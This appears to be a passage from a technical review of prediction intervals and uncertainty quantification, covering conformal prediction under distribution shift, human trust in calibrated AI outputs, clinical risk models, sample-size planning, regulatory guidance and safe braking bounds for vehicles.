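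The methods failed in different ways. Intervals from tree models stopped changing beyond the training range, as BART's do. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the entire range of outcomes. The choice of kernel could also raise or lower their coverage by up to 47 points. Ensembles ranked their errors correctly but made the intervals too narrow. Tuning on the original data did not help because improvements there did not predict improvements under hard shift.

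Weighted conformal prediction is the standard remedy when only the mix of inputs changes. It weights each calibration case by how much more common such cases are in the new population than in the old. If a clinic starts treating only patients on the trial's outer doses, the weights for the inner doses drop to zero and the interval widens from ±4.47 to about ±5.7 points, which is correct for those patients. For a patient at dose 20, no calibration case is relevant, so the method returns an infinite interval, which is equivalent to making no prediction.

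In the engineering tests, the weighted method produced no prediction for 85% of cases under hard shift, and knowing the exact weights would not have lowered that share. When it did produce predictions, its coverage was near 95% overall but only 67% for concrete, where it made few predictions. The weights correct for a change in the inputs but cannot detect a change in how the outcome depends on those inputs.

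A change of data source can damage coverage as much as a change of range. In *SteelAgent*, nominal 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel covered only about 38% of outcomes when all the data from one source were held out, a shortfall of 52.4 percentage points.

Shift can also make intervals too wide. In a simulation from *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the noise grows with the input, and the new cases have mostly low inputs. Nominal 90% conformal intervals covered 94.6% of the new cases and were 18% wider than necessary. Intervals that are too wide are safer than ones that are too narrow, but the calibration data alone don't show which error to expect. Lawal and colleagues advise splitting calibration data by the unit of deployment, such as machine or site, so that the test resembles the conditions in which the model will be used. They also recommend reporting refusals to predict as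 a separate result, because a model that covers 95% of the cases it predicts may predict very few.

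## Judging whether calibrated intervals justify trust

Even if a model passes all of these checks and its 95% intervals contain 95% of new outcomes, whether a doctor or a driver should trust it is a separate question. Trust is an attitude of the user, which Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, define as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions because the user expects it to perform an important task. A system is trustworthy if it performs that task well. Reliance means acting on the system's output, and a nurse with no time to check a dose may rely on software without trusting it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of conversations with chatbots, cites reviews that warn against mistaking users' dependence on a system for trustworthiness.

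Trust is justified when the system is trustworthy and the user has good reason to think so. The argument that this requires calibrated intervals has three premises:

1. To act safely on a prediction, a person needs to know how wrong it may be.
2. A point prediction does not provide this information.
3. An interval provides it only if its coverage matches its stated level.

If all three premises are true, nobody should trust a model with a safety-critical task unless its intervals are calibrated. The premises do not support the converse, that calibrated intervals are enough for trust, though people sometimes assume it.

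### Safety without calibrated intervals

Premise 1 is too strong, because people can sometimes act safely without knowing how wrong a prediction may be. A bound on the worst case may be enough. Suppose the drug in the trial works by blocking a receptor, and blocking it completely produces a response of 70 points. If toxicity starts at 90, no dose can be toxic, however badly the regression predicts. This bound depends on the pharmacology being right, just as an interval depends on its model. Engineers can also limit the harm that a wrong prediction causes. If a pump cannot deliver more than dose 10, no patient can receive dose 20 from it, even if the software wrongly recommends that dose.

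A long record of safe use can also justify trust. If a system has had no serious failures in n independent uses, the upper 95% limit for its failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.1% after 3,000 uses. The limit applies to the average failure rate across past uses, so it may not hold under distribution shift, and a new model has no record.

Establishing a low failure rate takes a lot of evidence. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests a method for medical images that uses prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that serve the same purpose in classification as intervals do in regression. The evidence supported an overall limit of 5% on severe errors in two of three imaging settings, but not a limit of 1% in any of them. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes at least 299 severe cases with no errors, and more if the researchers test several claims at once.

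Calibration does not have to be exact. If 95% intervals contain 99% of outcomes, they are wider than necessary but safe. If a user knows that a model's 95% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes, they can allow for the difference. Users therefore need only evidence of some limit on the error or on the harm it can do. Calibrated intervals are often the most practical way to provide that evidence when nobody can limit the harm and the model is too new to have a track record.

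### Calibrated but not trustworthy

A calibrated model can be useless. The earlier model that doesn't use the dose predicts the overall distribution of responses for every patient. With equal numbers of patients at each dose, its 95% interval is always 5.1 to 34.9 points. The interval has the right coverage overall, but it covers almost 100% of responses at the middle doses and only 76% at doses 1 and 10. Because it is the same for every dose, a doctor can't use it to choose between dose 3 and dose 8. A model that uses the dose and has plenty of data gives intervals about a quarter as wide.

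Good overall coverage can hide poor coverage in a small group. If a model's intervals contain 97% of outcomes in nine-tenths of cases and 77% in the rest, overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. Yet outcomes in the smaller group fall outside their intervals almost eight times as often, and they account for nearly half of all misses. If that group consists of the sickest patients, the intervals are least reliable for the people whom errors harm most.

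The conformal guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so intervals built from any one set can have lower coverage than stated. With 19 calibration cases, the minimum for a 95% interval, the intervals have about a one-in-seven chance of long-run coverage below 90%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small.

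Conformal prediction corrects a model's coverage without changing the model itself. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for retinal disease screening, some models' uncorrected prediction sets contained the right answer in at most 0.2% of cases. Conformal prediction brought coverage close to its target, but the models' probabilities remained poorly calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* cautions that coverage close to the target does not establish that a model is clinically useful or reliable for an individual patient.

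### What separating the sources adds

The 95% interval for a new patient at dose 20 is 63.5 ± 7.5 points. If the prediction follows a bell curve, the chance of a toxic response is the same whether that width comes from noise or from uncertainty about the line. If a doctor has to choose immediately between fixed options for one patient, only the total uncertainty matters.

Separating parameter uncertainty from noise is useful when there are other options. If parameter uncertainty is high, the team can collect more data near the new case, pass the case to someone who knows more about it, or set the software to refuse a prediction. If noise is high, the doctor can leave a wider safety margin, such as by starting with a lower dose, or look for a better measurement, such as the gene test in the earlier example.

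The split between parameter uncertainty and noise also matters when many people depend on the same model. Suppose a clinic gives dose 20 to 100 patients. Noise mostly cancels out in their average response, but an error in the fitted line biases every patient's prediction in the same direction. The 95% interval for their average is ±6.4 points. If the same predictive variance were all noise, the interval would be ±0.7. A high share of parameter uncertainty therefore means the model could fail for most of a clinic's patients at once.

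### A deferral rule and its costs

Deferral means passing a case to a person. If a review costs R, an uncaught error costs M, and the reviewer catches every error, a case is worth reviewing when

probability of error × M > R

For example, if missing an error is 20 times as bad as reviewing a case, a person should review every case with more than a 5% probability of error. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, because if a model assigns a 2% probability of error when the true probability is 10%, nobody will review cases that need it.

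In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a threshold on an uncertainty score instead. Their neural network outlined lesions on MRI scans, and they used dropout to score its uncertainty from 0 to 1. They counted an outline as unreliable if its overlap with a radiologist's outline was below 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives their error rates as approximate numbers per 100 scans, of which about 37 would have unreliable outlines.

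| Threshold | Scans sent for review | Unnecessary reviews | Unreliable outlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 54 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.52 | 44 | 13 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 37 | 8 | 9 |

The researchers chose 0.52 to maximize the sum of the share of unreliable outlines caught and the share of reliable ones passed. This sum doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. On these figures, 0.40 is better than 0.52 if missing an unreliable outline is more than about four times as bad as having to do a review, which seems likely before spinal surgery. The figures are also imprecise, because there were only 50 test patients. At 0.52 the score caught 84.3% of unreliable outlines, with a 95% interval of 62.4% to 94.5%. The score also measures total uncertainty, so a physician cannot tell from it whether an alert comes from a blurred lesion edge or an unfamiliar kind of scan.

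Deferring uncertain cases to people helps only if they do better than the model on those cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which decisions did not improve because users also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports better results from deferral in an online fact-checking experiment. The registered plan for the experiment's second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest along with the AI's prediction, but showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of selective automation. Participants gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident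 in their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI was confident.

### Experiments with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal prediction set, which was shorter when the model was more certain. The two kinds of list had the same coverage in calibration.

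Conformal sets improved participants' accuracy on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations compared with the three-answer lists and by 0.8 to 1.0 compared with no help. They did not consistently make participants faster. On the emotion task, participants were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers, but the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. The model alone was also more accurate than the assisted participants on the name task. When a model is more accurate than its users, giving them uncertainty information may still lead to worse decisions than letting the model decide alone.

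In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found a less consistent benefit. In their preregistered experiment, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from a very large number of labels. The researchers blurred some images or covered them with artificial snow or frost to imitate distribution shift. Of the shifted images that were easy for the model, people labeled 90% correctly when shown the model's top answer and its probability, and 80% when shown a prediction set. The table gives accuracy on the hard shifted images, grouped by the size of their prediction sets.

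| Help given | Smaller sets (average 30 labels) | Larger sets (average 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 52% |
| Top answer with probability | 17% | 41% |
| Ten answers with probabilities | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 51% |

Prediction sets were the best form of AI help on these images. But when the sets were large, people did about as well with no help, and the displays with badly calibrated probabilities made people's performance worse.

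The two experiments are compatible. Cresswell and colleagues offered at most 20 labels, and their conformal sets contained about two labels on average, so short lists accounted for much of the benefit. They also left out the model's probabilities, which in the other study may have helped people more than prediction sets did on easy images. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more credible, which makes it harder to define how a rational person should use one. Neither experiment tested intervals for a numerical outcome.

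### When calibrated confidence does not help

Even perfectly calibrated confidence can lead a sensible user to the wrong decision. Suppose an AI predicts a 60% chance of benefiting from a drug for every patient in two groups of equal size. A doctor's own estimate is 40% for the first group and 80% for the second, but the true rates are 80% and 40%. The AI is calibrated because 60% of the patients overall would benefit. But it gives both groups the same figure, so a doctor who combines it with their own estimate will still prefer to treat the second group, which is less likely to benefit.

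Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, call this a lack of alignment between the AI's confidence and the user's. They tested its effects in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. In three groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards players saw. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best color at least 15 percentage points more often. In a fourth group, the researchers adjusted the AI's probabilities to account for players' own confidence, which improved the rate of best guesses by only about 2 points.

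Experts can also disregard calibrated probabilities. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) adds that the radiologists knew the AI's scores were well calibrated, but many still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments.

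The user's calibration matters too. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyzed data on 227 radiologists from the same experiment. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. This correlation does not establish that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* found no benefit from a step meant to help physicians decide when to trust an AI's diagnosis. The ten physicians who used it were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the ten who did not, though a study that small could miss a useful effect.

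Information about similar cases looks more promising. In a controlled study with 272 participants, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on past cases like the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy, the usual practice, did not improve decisions. A user of the model with 95% overall coverage would likewise need to know whether the next case belongs to the group with 97% or 77% coverage.

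### Effects on trust and reliance

Chen and colleagues tested ranges for a numerical outcome in real work by giving 51 gig drivers in four US cities a tool that estimated earnings and recommended when to work. One group saw average earnings, and another also saw a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Before the drivers had worked with the tool, average trust was 4.18 out of 5 in the group that saw ranges and 3.34 in the group that did not. Nobody could know yet whether the ranges were accurate, so no evidence supported the extra trust. After the trial, trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

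Drivers in another group, who saw ranges with more cautious wording, reported less trust than those who saw ordinary ranges, but relied on the tool significantly more than those who saw only averages. These results are tentative because each group had only about 13 drivers and 18 drivers dropped out overall. Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges said they focused to some extent on the optimistic end, which would be dangerous in a safety problem.

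Duan and colleagues showed nine physicians 30 of the network's outlines, half of them with an uncertainty map. The maps raised average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Physicians also rated the outlines' quality higher with the maps, at 3.7 instead of 3.4, although the maps did not change the outlines. The researchers had chosen a third of the cases because their outlines were low quality, and greater trust in those would be a mistake. They did not measure whether physicians caught more errors, so the study is not evidence that the maps improved decisions.

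In another medical imaging study, *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to outline meningiomas, a common type of brain tumor. The team, based mainly at UCSF, measured the accuracy of the outlines, whether the uncertainty maps matched regions that neuroradiologists found ambiguous, and the calibration of credible intervals for tumor volume. The volume estimates were well calibrated on a test set of 68 scans from 43 patients. The paper's summary states that a lack of calibrated uncertainty limits clinicians' trust, but the paper reports no measurement of trust, so it isn't evidence for that claim. UCSF's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis* quotes one of the researchers, who says only that the method "has the potential to substantially increase trust".

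Uncertainty information can also change people's behavior without improving their judgment. In the research reviewed by *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, hedged wording made users accept fewer of an AI's answers but did not make the users more accurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with language models, found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, and marking it on relationships within the answer made them check outside sources less. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment moves toward the AI's stated confidence. This helps overconfident people if the AI is less confident than they are, but it can make well-calibrated people less calibrated.

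Users may also lose trust in a model that is working as promised. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of clinical research, found studies in which trust fell sharply after clinicians saw errors, even though the system performed within expected bounds. Even with calibrated 95% intervals, a doctor with 20 independent cases has a 64% chance of seeing at least one outcome fall outside its interval. Users need to know this before they start, or they may abandon a good model after its first miss.

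### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, report how the system performs for specific groups of people. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the risk that people will rely on a system too readily.

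None of these articles explicitly requires a prediction interval or any other measure of uncertainty for an individual prediction. A provider could declare the kind of overall accuracy figure that failed to improve decisions in Wang's study. The provision on specific groups is more useful because it could reveal a gap like the one between 97% and 77%, if the provider tests the right groups.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

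## Using uncertainty intervals in clinical risk prediction

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will have some outcome, such as death within 30 days. Doctors use these estimates to advise patients and choose treatments. Most models report only a single figure, but CRASH, an online tool for patients with head injuries, also gives an interval. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows its output for a hypothetical 54-year-old, whose estimated risk of death or severe disability at six months is 59%, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval is for the risk itself, so it includes parameter uncertainty but not noise. IMPACT, another tool for the same kind of injury, gives no interval.

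Users get a single risk figure partly because of how developers publish their models. Developers typically publish a fixed equation or a web page that evaluates one. To calculate an interval, users would also need the covariance matrix of the coefficients, a large set of refitted models or the original data. Developers rarely supply any of these.

Riley and colleagues give five reasons for reporting the uncertainty:

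1. A single figure hides how much the estimate might change if the developers had studied a different sample of patients.
2. Health services can see how strong the evidence behind a model is before they adopt it, and where they need more research.
3. Journal reviewers and regulators can spot models that rest on too few patients.
4. Wide intervals for one group can reveal that the data contain too few patients like them.
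5. Doctors can answer patients who ask how sure the figure is.

These reasons matter only if the uncertainty is large, as it can be in small samples. Riley and colleagues reproduce a simulation with one genuine predictor and ten irrelevant ones, in which half of the population has the outcome. The researchers developed six models on samples of 50 to 5,000 people. For each model, they drew 1,000 plausible risks for each of nine individuals, whose true risks ranged from 10% to 90%. In the smaller samples, the plausible risks for one person often covered almost the entire range from 0% to 100%.

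The same problem occurs with real data. Riley and colleagues developed two models for death within 30 days of a heart attack, one on 40,830 patients from the GUSTO-I trial and the other on 500 of them, 35 of whom died. They used the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data and collects the predictions. For one patient, the model developed on 500 patients estimated a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 58%.

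A narrow interval can still be wrong if the model is miscalibrated. When researchers tested a model predicting breast cancer recurrence on new patients, those with an estimated risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 25% to 45%. An interval calculated from the original data could not have shown this, so Riley and colleagues also call for calibration checks on new patients.

### When averaging changes the decision

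Suppose a patient would choose a prostate biopsy if the risk of cancer were at least 5%. In an example from Riley and colleagues, the plug-in risk from a logistic regression is 5.1% and the mean of the bootstrap risks is 4.7%, so the patient would choose a biopsy based on the first estimate but not the second.

The mean is the right figure to compare with the threshold because the benefit of acting rises in a straight line with the risk. *Progression to the mean*, by Mohsen Sadatsafavi and Richard Riley, gives the formula. If p is the risk and t is the threshold, then

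net benefit of acting = (p − t)/(1 − t)

where 1 is the benefit of acting for a patient who has the disease. Averaging over an uncertain p simply replaces it with its mean, and the spread has no further effect. At a risk of 4.7%, the net benefit of a biopsy is −0.003, so having one anyway would lose only 0.3% of the benefit of finding a cancer. A decision that changes because of such a small difference was a close call to begin with.

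Averaging usually moves a logistic prediction toward 50%, as in the earlier example where it raised a 12% risk of harm to 16%. Raising the log-odds of harm by one posterior standard deviation in that example gives a risk of 27%, and lowering it by the same amount gives 5%. The average of the two is above 12% because the S-shaped curve is steeper on the side nearer 50%. If the posterior for the log-odds η is symmetric around its mean, every such pair of values has the same effect, so:

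- mean risk ≥ plug-in risk when the mean of η is below 0
- mean risk ≤ plug-in risk when the mean of η is above 0

Sadatsafavi and Riley describe this effect correctly in words, but the inequality they print for positive η has the wrong sign.

In the biopsy example, the estimated risk falls instead, from 5.1% to 4.7%. The median of the bootstrap risks was 4.3%, so the distribution was not centered on the plug-in estimate. Riley and colleagues treat the bootstrap mean of 4.7% as more accurate, but the original fit may have lowered the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, just as refitting the model to resampled data did. The standard bootstrap correction for such bias would raise the original estimate to 5.5%, which favors a biopsy again. The example shows that accounting for parameter uncertainty can change a decision, but not that 4.7% is the better estimate.

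In a more typical case, Sadatsafavi and Riley fitted a model to 500 of the GUSTO-I patients, 27 of whom died. For a 61-year-old patient, a flat prior gave a plug-in risk of 3.2%, a posterior mean of 3.6% and a 95% credible interval of 1.1% to 8.5%. A Gaussian prior that shrinks the coefficients toward zero gave a plug-in risk of 4.4% and a posterior mean of 4.8%. Changing the prior therefore changed the estimated risk more than averaging over the posterior did, and it moved the patient across a plausible treatment threshold of 4%.

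They also examined whether the posterior mean leads to better decisions. They repeatedly drew samples of 250, 500 or 1,000 GUSTO-I patients, developed models on each sample and tested them on the remaining patients. The table shows how many patients a plug-in model would need to match the net benefit of the posterior mean at a treatment threshold of 2%. The last three priors shrink the coefficients to some degree.

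| Prior | Posterior mean from 250 patients | From 500 | From 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 520 | 836 | 1,392 |
| Jeffreys | 327 | 563 | 1,132 |
| Log-F | 401 | 627 | 1,120 |
| Gaussian | 295 | 559 | 1,078 |

The gain was largest with a flat prior and 250 patients, where decisions based on plug-in risks were worse than treating everyone. A better prior could also have provided much of that gain. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the posterior mean again did better for every prior and sample size, though in one case the difference was too small to distinguish from simulation error.

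In 4,500 further simulations with invented data, the posterior mean kept its advantage at low thresholds but did slightly worse when the threshold was above the 75th percentile of the true risks. This was probably because most of the risks were below 50%, so averaging raised the predictions overall and led to some unnecessary treatment. Decision theory guarantees only that the posterior mean is best on average over the analyst's own prior, and none of the priors matched the distribution that generated the true coefficients.

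The 95% credible intervals in these simulations had average coverage between 92% and 96%. But when a model had the wrong form, Sadatsafavi and Riley measured how often the intervals contained the best risk estimate that form could give, rather than the patient's true risk. The result therefore supports the calculation of parameter uncertainty but does not show that the intervals account for the error caused by a wrong model form.

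### Why yes-or-no outcomes are different

In the ten-patient drug trial, parameter uncertainty made the prediction interval wider. With a yes-or-no outcome, it has no such effect. If the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the mean risk is m, the law of total variance gives

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the predictive variance, which depends only on the mean risk. For a mean risk of 0.3, it is always 0.21:

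| Posterior standard deviation of the risk | Noise | Parameter uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2096 | 0.0004 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

In both rows, the prediction for the next patient is a 30% chance of yes and a 70% chance of no. A hundredfold increase in the variance of the risk changes only the split. A prediction interval doesn't help either, because any range with 95% probability must include both outcomes.

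### Whether to show patients the interval

Some statisticians oppose showing patients an interval around a risk. If a doctor says that about 30 of 100 people like the patient will die within five years, that already expresses uncertainty, because nobody knows whether the patient will be one of the 30. Adding that the 30% is itself uncertain makes the conversation harder without changing the patient's chances.

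The argument is sound for a single immediate decision but weaker when someone could gather more evidence. Suppose patients with certain characteristics have a true risk of either 10% or 50%, with equal probability, and treatment is worthwhile above 40%. The mean is 30%, so the best decision for now is not to treat. But a larger study would have an even chance of showing that all of these patients need treatment. If the two possibilities were 28% and 32%, the mean would still be 30%, but the study would not change the decision.

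The doctor's statement about 100 people also depends on how uncertain the risk is. If the posterior standard deviation of the risk is 0.02, about 30 people will die, give or take 5. If it is 0.2, the number will be 30, give or take 20, because any error in the estimated risk applies to all 100 people, as it did for the clinic's 100 patients at dose 20.

The patients Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member of a group for people affected by Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant telling a patient that their chance of survival was 70%. The member later wondered how reliable that figure was, and thought an interval might have led to a different choice of treatment. The member also called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about a model's uncertainty, but accepted that some would not want to know. These views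 came from discussions with volunteers, so they don't measure what most patients want.

Others worry that the information will make patients anxious or reduce their trust in doctors. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration advises caution because uncertainty about a risk may be upsetting and hard to understand. Experiments with users also give little reason to assume that an interval alone will improve decisions.

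Riley and colleagues want developers to calculate the uncertainty in every case and doctors to judge whether to discuss it with each patient. The same interval can lead patients to different decisions. If a patient's risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval of 0.1% to 10%, an 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more tests because the risk could be as high as 10%.

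### Choosing a sample size from the interval width

Developers can estimate how wide a model's intervals will be before they collect any data. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025), the variance of a patient's estimated log-odds in a logistic regression is

variance = xI⁻¹xᵀ / n

where x holds the patient's predictor values, I is the average information that one participant provides, and n is the number of participants. To calculate I, developers need a provisional model and the expected mix of patients, usually from earlier studies. They can then choose a target width for the interval and solve for n.

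For example, one model predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three signs: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. An older method for calculating sample size, which aims for an accurate average risk and limited overfitting, gives a minimum of 453 participants. With that sample size, patients with all three signs would have an estimated risk of 49%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 70%. Making every patient's interval no more than 10 percentage points wide would take 9,126 participants.

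Those extra participants would help little if doctors give preventive treatment at a risk of about 6%, as the original developers suggest. The whole interval from 28% to 70% is above that threshold, so narrowing it would not change the treatment decision. An interval of 5% to 30% would be more of a problem, despite being narrower, because it includes the threshold.

If the treatment were expensive or had serious side effects, the threshold might be 20%. The main concern would be patients whose only sign is a previous ulcer or amputation, who have a risk of about 13%. With 453 participants, about 18% of the uncertainty distribution for these patients would be above the threshold. Riley and colleagues calculate that 1,224 participants would narrow the interval for these patients to about 15 percentage points, leaving about 7% of the distribution above the threshold.

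An interval can cross the threshold without being a problem. Patients whose only sign is loss of feeling have a risk of 6.3%, and no realistic study could reliably show that this is above the 6% threshold. But by the formula for net benefit, treating them gains only 0.3% of the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise develop an ulcer, so a wrong decision would do very little harm. More data are most valuable when the interval crosses the threshold and extends well beyond it.

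A second example concerns acute kidney injury in intensive care. The older method gives a minimum sample size of 511 patients, at which the average interval would be 17 percentage points wide. A patient with a true risk of 20% would typically have an interval of about 10% to 40%. Using an existing dataset of 20,413 patients reduces the average width to 2.7 percentage points.

The kidney example also shows how an average can hide differences between groups. With ethnicity in the model and 795 participants, the average interval is 13 points wide for White patients and 35 for Asian patients, who make up about 2% of the data. With ethnicity left out and 511 participants, the average is 17 points for both groups. The intervals for Asian patients are narrower in the second model only because it assumes that ethnicity makes no difference once it has accounted for the other predictors. The equal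 widths make this model look fairer, but the data may be unable to test that assumption, as with the straight line at dose 20.

In a second part of the same work, Riley and colleagues extend the method to outcomes that develop over time, using breast cancer recurrence within five years as an example. The older minimum sample size is 355 participants, but about 920 are needed to get intervals narrower than 20 percentage points for everyone with a true risk of 30% or less. With the larger sample, the average probability that these patients' estimated risk falls on the wrong side of a 20% threshold for chemotherapy drops from 18% to 12%. The calculation assumes that each patient's rate of recurrence stays constant over time, although intervals from more flexible models had similar widths in two tests.

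### Tests on patient data

Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019) reported an early test of Bayesian uncertainty in intensive care in *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*. They trained a Bayesian neural network to predict patient deaths from records in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. They measured uncertainty as the variance of predicted risk across draws of the network's weights. The most uncertain 20% of patients contributed about 20 times as much to the prediction loss as the most certain 20%.

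Some of that difference arises because the variance of a risk with mean m cannot exceed m(1 − m), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% but only about 0.01 at a risk of 1%. Most patients survived, so the most certain predictions were mostly for low-risk patients, whose outcomes are easy to predict. Ranking patients by predicted risk alone would probably reproduce part of the result.

The researchers also excluded 7,821 newborns from training and then tested the network on their records, replacing age and weight with average values from the training data. The network's uncertainty was about 230% higher for them on average. This is encouraging, but newborns differ from adults in many other measurements, so they are easier to detect than an adult with an unusual combination of symptoms.

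Later work has used uncertainty to select individual patients for further investigation. Riley and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Fanconi and colleagues used Bayesian logistic regression to predict which cancer patients would need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Fanconi's team flagged patients whose uncertainty intervals included the 20% risk threshold and suggested getting more information before classifying them. The predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

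The studies of spinal tuberculosis and brain tumors described earlier are more recent, but neither measured whether patients had better health as a result.

### What FDA guidance covers

FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) covers analyses that support a drug's safety and effectiveness. It describes the credible interval as a way to quantify uncertainty around an estimated treatment effect, alongside the posterior mean and the probability that the effect is above zero. It also covers how to measure the prior's influence and test the sensitivity of the results. These recommendations concern trial results, not a prediction model's risk estimates for individual patients.

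Prediction software can fall under separate FDA guidance on medical devices that use AI. The agency released a draft in January 2025 with recommendations for the design, maintenance and marketing submissions of such devices, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An FDA agenda lists the final version as a lower priority. More recently, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is a priority for fiscal year 2027. FDA guidance is generally not binding, so even a final version that recommended uncertainty intervals would not by itself oblige developers to provide them.

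## Using uncertainty bounds in transport

A doctor can order another test before acting on an uncertain prediction, but a car approaching an obstacle has only a moment to decide whether to brake. Suppose the car's software estimates from a camera image that a stationary obstacle is 50 m ahead. The parameter uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1 m and the noise has one of 2 m. The variances add up to 5, so the predictive standard deviation is 2.24 m. Only an obstacle that is closer than expected is dangerous, so the software needs a one-sided bound. If the predictive distribution is a bell curve, the 99.9% lower bound is

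50 − 3.09 × 2.24 = 43.1 m

At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 m during a reaction time of half a second. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 20²/(2 × 7) = 28.6 m, so the car needs 38.6 m to stop. That is 4.5 m less than the bound.

Suppose the car is in fog unlike anything in its training data, and the parameter standard deviation rises to 6 m. The best estimate is still 50 m, but the lower bound falls to 30.5 m. The car must slow to 17.4 m/s or less to be able to stop within that distance. At 20 m/s, there is a 3.5% chance that the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance.

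Software that accounted only for noise would put the bound at 43.8 m in both conditions and would not slow the vehicle. Including parameter uncertainty helps only if the estimate of it rises in fog, which is not guaranteed.

### The tail and the test burden

The factor of 3.09 is correct only if the errors follow a bell curve. If they have the same standard deviation but follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the correct 99.9% bound in clear weather is 38.7 m, which leaves almost no margin. The original bound of 43.1 m would fail in 0.6% of cases, six times as often as claimed. A check at the 95% level would not reveal the problem, because the bell curve's 95% lower bound would hold in 96% of cases.

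In *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*, Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) estimate a taxiing aircraft's position from images. They recalibrate the estimate with a multivariate Student-t distribution to allow for heavier tails.

To support a 99.9% bound directly at 95% confidence, a team needs about 3,000 independent cases without a miss, by the earlier 3/n limit, or about 4,700 with one miss. A bound with coverage of exactly 99.9% has a 95% chance of at least one miss in 3,000 cases, so it would usually fail the zero-miss test. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 28,000.

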